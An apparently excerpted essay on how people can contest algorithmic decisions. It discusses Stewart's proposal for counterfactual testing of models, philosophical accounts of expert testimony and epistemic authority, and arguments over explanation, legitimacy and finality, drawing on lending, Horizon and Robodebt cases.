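An explanation gives the customer the company's account of what happened. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) proposes a way for her to test it. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, she could ask to use a copy of the system that made it, without seeing the code. She could then submit up to 50 altered versions of her own case and see how the results changed. If a change that shouldn't matter altered the result, she would have grounds for an appeal, and the organisation would have to justify the difference.

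The resident could run a small black-box audit of her refusal by changing only the address on her application. She, rather than the lender, would choose the comparison.

Loomis could have tested the formula by changing only the sex entered for him. A different score would have confirmed his complaint that the formula took sex into account, although it might not have shown whether men were being compared with other men or treated as riskier. The Houston teachers could not have checked their scores by changing only their own details, because each score also depended on other teachers' data.

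Stewart supports the proposal with 168 legal cases about algorithms. Among those that had ended, people who got at least some evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, and people who got none succeeded in 1 of 11. The quality of the company's explanation made little difference.

Stewart acknowledges that these figures can't show that access causes success, since lawyers may never file a case they can't prove, and people with strong cases may be more likely to obtain evidence. Stewart's classification of the cases is also a problem. When it was unclear whether people had access, Stewart counted them as having some if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system. People with such a claim probably had a better case to begin with, so the measure of access partly measures how strong the case was.

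Some of the classifications are also doubtful. The paper lists six lawsuits against online platforms as having failed even though the algorithms were fully scrutinized. Two of them, *Gonzalez v. Google* and *Twitter v. Taamneh*, reached the US Supreme Court on motions to dismiss, before the companies would normally have had to hand over evidence. The case for the proposal therefore rests more on fairness than on the numbers. Stewart also makes the fairness argument that claims should fail on the evidence rather than because claimants couldn't obtain it.

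A company could cheat by making the test copy behave better than the real system, as Volkswagen did with its engines in emissions tests. To prevent this, Stewart proposes unannounced tests by regulators and mandatory logs that would reveal any difference. Applicants might also use the queries to learn how to game the score, which is one reason for the limit of 50. A test can also show that an input affects the result without showing that it shouldn't. Few people would call it unfair, for example, if a lower income changed the result.

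The proposal would also require the company to preserve the evidence, including the version of the model that made the decision. If any went missing, the burden of proof would shift to the company. A lender that had deleted its old software could then lose to the resident even if a fraud check really had blocked her application.

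## Theories of who deserves to be believed or obeyed

Philosophers have separate theories of what makes someone worth believing and what gives someone the right to decide. A court, for example, can order a lender to compensate an applicant it refused without giving anyone a good reason to believe that her postcode caused the refusal. Both kinds of theory matter to people who have to rely on someone else's account of an algorithm because they can't check it themselves.

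### Choosing between two experts

Suppose the refused resident hires an auditor, who concludes that the lender turned her down because of her address. The lender's own auditor blames a fraud check. She can't read code, so it is hard to see how she could choose between them. The philosopher John Hardwig thought that a layperson's trust in an expert has to be blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, disagrees. The resident may never grasp an auditor's reasons, but she can have reasons of her own for thinking that one auditor's are better. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence she could use:

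- the arguments each expert gives, including replies to the other
- agreement from other experts
- assessments of the two experts by people who know the field, including formal qualifications
- the experts' interests and biases
- their past records

Someone who can't judge most of the technical arguments can still notice if one auditor answers every point the other makes and gets no answers back. Goldman counts this as some evidence that the first auditor knows more. He puts less weight on quick, smooth replies, because a well-coached witness can produce those too.

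An expert's interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. Of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The companies may have chosen more promising drugs, so the gap doesn't prove bias, but it is a good reason to ask who paid. Asking won't help the resident much, because each auditor works for one side. A bias that runs through a whole field is even harder for her to detect, since the other experts she might consult would share it.

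Goldman thinks experts' past records may be the best evidence of whom to believe, but someone who can't answer a technical question seems unable to judge whether an expert answered it correctly. His solution is that some answers become easy to check later. Few people in 2000 could have worked out whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to look up and see. An auditor makes the same kind of claim by predicting that the lender will approve the same application from another address. A claim about why deleted software refused someone last year may never become checkable, so auditors can more easily build a record on what systems do than on what caused a single decision.

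### When another opinion adds nothing

Consulting more experts helps only if their opinions are at least partly independent. Suppose a resident starts with a 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4, that a lender used her postcode. An auditor is four times as likely to report this if it is true as if it is false, so one auditor's report multiplies the odds by 4 to give even odds, or 50%. If another auditor independently finds the same, the odds become 4 to 1, or 80%. If the other auditor merely repeats the first report, the probability stays at 50%.

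Goldman's proof of this depends on one ratio. If *H* is the charge against the lender, and *X* and *Y* are the two auditors' reports that it is true, then

odds after both reports = starting odds × [P(*X* | *H*) / P(*X* | not *H*)] × [P(*Y* | *X*, *H*) / P(*Y* | *X*, not *H*)]

The last factor compares how likely *Y* is to agree with *X* when *X* is right and when *X* is wrong. An auditor who agrees equally often in both cases adds nothing, even if she sometimes refuses to agree.

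| How the other auditor works | Last factor | Probability after both reports |
|---|---|---|
| Investigates independently | 4 | 80% |
| Reviews the report, endorsing 90% of correct findings and 60% of wrong ones | 1.5 | 60% |
| Endorses 80% of findings, whether right or wrong | 1 | 50% |
| Repeats every finding | 1 | 50% |

The number of experts on each side is by itself a poor guide to whom to believe, because experts who work separately may rely on the same evidence. Two auditors who have never met can make the same mistake if a lender selects the same files for both. METR's investigators and OpenAI's own analysts both relied on data that OpenAI supplied.

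Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but holds that a dependent opinion can sometimes add something. For example, it might do so when the resident doesn't know how good the original auditor is. If a well-informed person carefully chose to follow that auditor, the choice is some evidence of the auditor's competence. The calculation leaves this out because it treats each auditor's reliability as known.

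### Letting someone else's judgement replace your own

Once the resident has found an auditor she trusts, she still has to decide what to do with her own opinion. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argued in a 2012 book that she should sometimes set it aside. In *Epistemic Authority*, a review of the book, Baril explains that the argument begins with self-trust. People have to trust their own faculties because they can't test them without using them. Other people have similar faculties, so consistency requires some trust in those people too. If the resident conscientiously judges that she will do better by believing the auditor than by working out the answer herself, the auditor's belief should replace her other reasons on the question, not be added to them. Zagzebski calls this preemption.

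A simple calculation gives Zagzebski some support. Suppose the auditor is right about 80% of yes-or-no questions and the resident about 60%, and their mistakes are independent. If the resident always adopts the auditor's answer, she will be right 80% of the time. If she keeps her own answer in a random quarter of their disagreements, that falls to 75%. Zagzebski took this argument from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who applied it to someone deciding whether to sell shares.

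In *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, Keren replies that someone considering a question can suspend judgement, unlike a shareholder, who must either sell or keep the shares. The resident and the auditor would agree on 56% of questions, and when they agreed they would be right about 86% of the time. If she suspended judgement whenever they disagreed, she would believe something false on 8% of questions instead of 20%, but would leave 44% open. Someone reading a court's judgment can also leave the question open, even though the court has to decide the case.

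Keren also objects that the resident shouldn't believe the auditor just because the auditor is more likely to be right than she is. If she would almost certainly get a question wrong and the auditor would probably get it wrong too, she has no good reason to believe either answer. She needs grounds for thinking that the auditor has good reasons for the answer. Keren still thinks people are often right to let an expert's judgement replace their own.

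*Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) criticises preemption in cases where a person already agrees with the authority. Its criticism suggests that it would be odd for a resident with a copy of the lender's postcode list to stop counting the list as a reason just because an auditor had reached the same conclusion. Baril raises a different concern about moral questions, where understanding one's own reasons may be part of living well. Someone could accept an auditor's word that a lender uses postcodes and still want to decide for herself whether that is fair.

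### Expertise without a certificate

Judging expertise by formal qualifications can lead people to overlook experts who lack them. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) discusses sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, whose land was contaminated by fallout from the Chernobyl disaster. The sociologist Brian Wynne found that the farmers knew a great deal about how their sheep behaved and how rainwater moved across the hills, and had long experience of farming near the Windscale-Sellafield nuclear plant. Government scientists were reluctant to take the farmers' advice, although it was directly relevant to limiting the contamination.

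Collins and Evans say the farmers had contributory expertise, which means enough skill to add to the work of a field. They contrast this with interactional expertise, which means enough knowledge to hold an informed conversation with the people who do the work. The two groups could have combined what they knew if the scientists had learned to understand the farmers, or if a go-between, such as a Greenpeace scientist, had represented the farmers, who did not need to become radiation scientists themselves. A similar arrangement could have helped with Horizon, since sub-postmasters knew what they had done at the counter and Fujitsu's engineers knew the software.

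Collins and Evans reject the phrase "lay expertise". They think that experts without certificates form small groups with specialised experience, and that everybody else, including scientists from unrelated fields, takes part as a citizen. On their view, a physicist has no more technical standing than a baker in a dispute over lending software. They also think that being affected by a system gives someone a political claim to be heard but doesn't by itself make them an expert on it. Standpoint theory gives more weight to a person's position in society.

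They admit that they say almost nothing about which fields count, such as why astronomy does and astrology doesn't. Rip (2003), in *Constructing Expertise*, criticises them for starting from core-sets, the small groups of scientists directly involved in a controversy. This is awkward when an algorithm is secret, because the only people with direct experience of its workings may be employees of the company that owns it.

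### Trusting a system without seeing inside it

Some philosophers think people can have good reason to trust an algorithm's output even if nobody can explain how the algorithm produced it. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, calls his version of this view computational reliabilism. A person is justified in believing an output if it came from a reliable algorithm, meaning one that gives true outputs most of the time. People trust microscopes on similar grounds, although most people couldn't explain the optics.

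Durán says that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record" and describes three kinds of indicator. The first is technical performance, such as accuracy in tests against real cases. The second is whether the system fits established scientific knowledge and draws on the right expertise. The third is scrutiny by other people, including attempts to repeat the results.

Durán uses a 2016 study by Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang to show why accuracy isn't enough. They trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. When they randomly assigned the labels, the network did no better than guessing, which suggests that it had detected a real difference between the sets of photographs. But whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, and no accepted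 science connects it to the shape of a face. Durán concludes that the score didn't justify believing that a particular person was a criminal.

A system can also be reliable in one place but not in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments with some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched the judgement of local doctors.

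Lending poses a further difficulty for this approach. A lender learns whether the people it approved repaid their loans, but it usually can't learn whether the people it refused would have, so its record is weakest for the applicants most likely to complain. Even a complete record of repayments would only show how well the model predicted default, not whether it relied on income or postcode. Durán's theory can give someone a reason to believe a prediction, but a refused applicant often wants to know how the lender reached it.

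### Reasons as well as results

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2021) argues that institutions owe people explanations as well as accurate decisions. Her examples include the school system in Washington, D.C., which introduced a model in 2009 to help decide which teachers to dismiss. Teachers couldn't find anyone who could explain its results. Even if such a model were right about 95% of teachers, a dismissed teacher couldn't tell whether she was among the other 5%, or what she could have done differently.

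Vredenburgh bases the right to explanation on what she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to influence the rules, adapt their behaviour to them, and challenge mistakes or unfairness. She thinks this matters most in institutions that have power over people who can't reasonably avoid them. Her argument would apply just as well to a bureaucracy that used no computers.

People who are given evidence of unfairness may not recognise it. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for several service jobs he was qualified for, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants would not have had a lawyer in the family to see what the evidence might mean. Vredenburgh therefore wants decision-makers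 to state the rule they applied and their reasons for using it.

A short explanation may be too vague to use, and a detailed one may be too burdensome to produce or understand. Vredenburgh would require only a high-level description of the rules, with free expert help for those who need it. Such a description would have been enough, without the code, to expose a serious flaw in the Australian government's "Robodebt" scheme, which calculated whether people on benefits owed money. The scheme spread each person's yearly income evenly across the fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which they had correctly claimed benefits for having no income.

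Vredenburgh's proposal works less well when nobody wrote the rule. She suggests describing a complicated model with a simpler one that gives matching results, but the simpler model, like an auditor's surrogate, can be wrong about untested cases. Requiring an explanation therefore doesn't guarantee that the applicant will get the one she needs.

A supporter of reliability might reply that most patients would choose a more effective treatment over one that doctors can explain. *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* (Lazar, 2022) answers that medicine is a special case. Researchers can test treatments in controlled trials, and patients have reason to trust their doctors, who also want them to recover. A lender and a refused applicant don't have the same interests, and the lender's decision affects what anyone can later learn about the applicant. Lazar also thinks that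 accuracy can't settle whether someone has the right to exercise power.

### What gives anyone the right to decide

Raz made one of the best-known attempts to explain what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's, and he returns to the question in *The Problem of Authority*. By his usual test, someone's authority is justified if people would act better on the reasons they already have by following that person's directives than by trying to follow those reasons themselves. Suppose a lender wants to avoid discriminating, and a regulator has studied 40 lenders and knows which variables tend to stand in for race. If the lender would discriminate less by obeying the regulator's list of banned variables than by relying on its own analysis, the regulator passes the test on that subject.

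Zagzebski modelled her account of belief on this one, but Keren points out that a command can create a reason to act, while an expert's statement can only pass on reasons for belief that the expert already has. People have a duty to drive on the left, for example, only once an authority has chosen that side of the road. Similarly, the regulator gives lenders a new reason not to use postcodes when it bans them, but its announcement that a particular lender used postcodes last year gives nobody a good reason to believe this unless the regulator has evidence.

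Kirby, in *The Service Conception*, asks whether Raz also assumes that people must reliably believe that an authority passes the test. This matters if the regulator's list is secret, because lenders who couldn't assess the list would have no way of knowing that they were right to follow it, even though it might be excellent.

*Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's test, which is based on results, doesn't capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. If a consulting firm produced a better list than the regulator, the firm would seem to pass the test more easily, even though no legislature had given it power over lenders. Lazar avoids this result by requiring authorisation, typically through a democratic process, and he thinks people have reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator.

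Authorisation also needs to be public. Lazar imagines a town that lets a computer choose 1,000 litter constables in secret and keeps no record of their names. A constable who tells someone to pick up litter can't prove he has any authority, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give him any. He argues on similar grounds that citizens must be able to find out whether people who use algorithms to exercise power are acting within their rights and by the proper rules.

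Vredenburgh is mainly concerned with explaining a decision to the person facing it, while Lazar thinks the explanation is owed primarily to the political community. If publishing a formula would help people cheat, Lazar would allow the institution to explain it to the public's representatives instead. New York's Apple Card inquiry came closer to meeting Lazar's demand than Vredenburgh's, because a public department saw the bank's data but individual customers didn't.

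Lazar's argument is also stronger for some institutions than for others. A government agency acts in the public's name, and a platform that enforces copyright law does a job that a public body might otherwise do. An ordinary lender has only the public's permission to operate. Lazar thinks the lender must be able to show that it has this permission, but he accepts that his full set of procedural rules may not apply to it.

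### A final decision can be wrong

Even an authorised decision-maker can make a mistake. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart compared a court to the scorer in a game. An official scorer's rulings are final, but the scorer is supposed to apply the scoring rule and can apply it wrongly. If the rule were that the score is whatever the scorer says, the players would be playing a different game.

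Under Hart's distinction, people can accept that a ruling binds them without accepting that it is true. When the High Court found in 2007 that Horizon had been working properly, its ruling settled what Lee Castleton had to pay but couldn't make the software reliable. Finality is useful because a game in which players could reopen every point would never end. Hart thought a game could survive some bad rulings, but not if the scorer ignored the scoring rule too often.

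### Expert, procedure or neither

On one view, the most expert interpreter should have the last word. Raz's test gives this view some support, because a dispute over whether a program contains an income check seems to call for someone who can read the code. But the Cumbrian case shows that one dispute can involve several kinds of expertise, and Goldman's resident may struggle to tell who has the most. Expertise on the facts also doesn't settle what people ought to do about them. Upstart's monitor could measure how much accuracy a fairer model would lose, but it had no special standing to decide how much a lender should give up. It is more plausible to give experts the last word only on factual questions, but somebody would then have to decide which questions were factual, and an expert could easily present a choice about fairness as a technical one.

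People who can't agree on an answer, or on who the experts are, may still agree on a fair public procedure for settling the matter. Collins and Evans point out that political decisions often have to be made before scientists agree. A procedure can also give the affected person a hearing, which Vredenburgh would want, and get its power from public authorisation, as Lazar requires.

The main objection is that no procedure can make a false account true. Collins and Evans describe a dispute over the brain in nineteenth-century Edinburgh, where the scientists' political positions influenced what they saw. Asking local politicians to vote on the structure of the brain would have been an absurd way to correct this. A vote on whether a lender's code contained a postcode rule would be no better. Supporters can reply that in a good procedure, people gather evidence and consult experts before deciding.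 But the result still depends on the evidence presented, and equal speaking time doesn't make two sides equal if only one has the records.

These problems might suggest that no single interpreter should have the last word. Courts, auditors, journalists and affected people could all investigate and correct each other's mistakes. The Horizon cases support this view, since the developer's account survived for years partly because so few people outside the Post Office and Fujitsu could examine it. But many interpreters help only if they are partly independent.

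Leaving a dispute open also favours whoever benefits from the existing decision. The resident has no loan while the investigators argue, but the lender can wait. Someone therefore has to be able to order a remedy before everybody agrees. Under Hart's distinction, a court can settle what the lender must do now without forbidding anyone to show later that the court was mistaken. It is harder to decide when new evidence should reopen the case. Making cases too difficult to reopen may leave people living with a decision that everyone knows is wrong, but if reopening them is too easy, neither the resident nor the lender can rely on the result.
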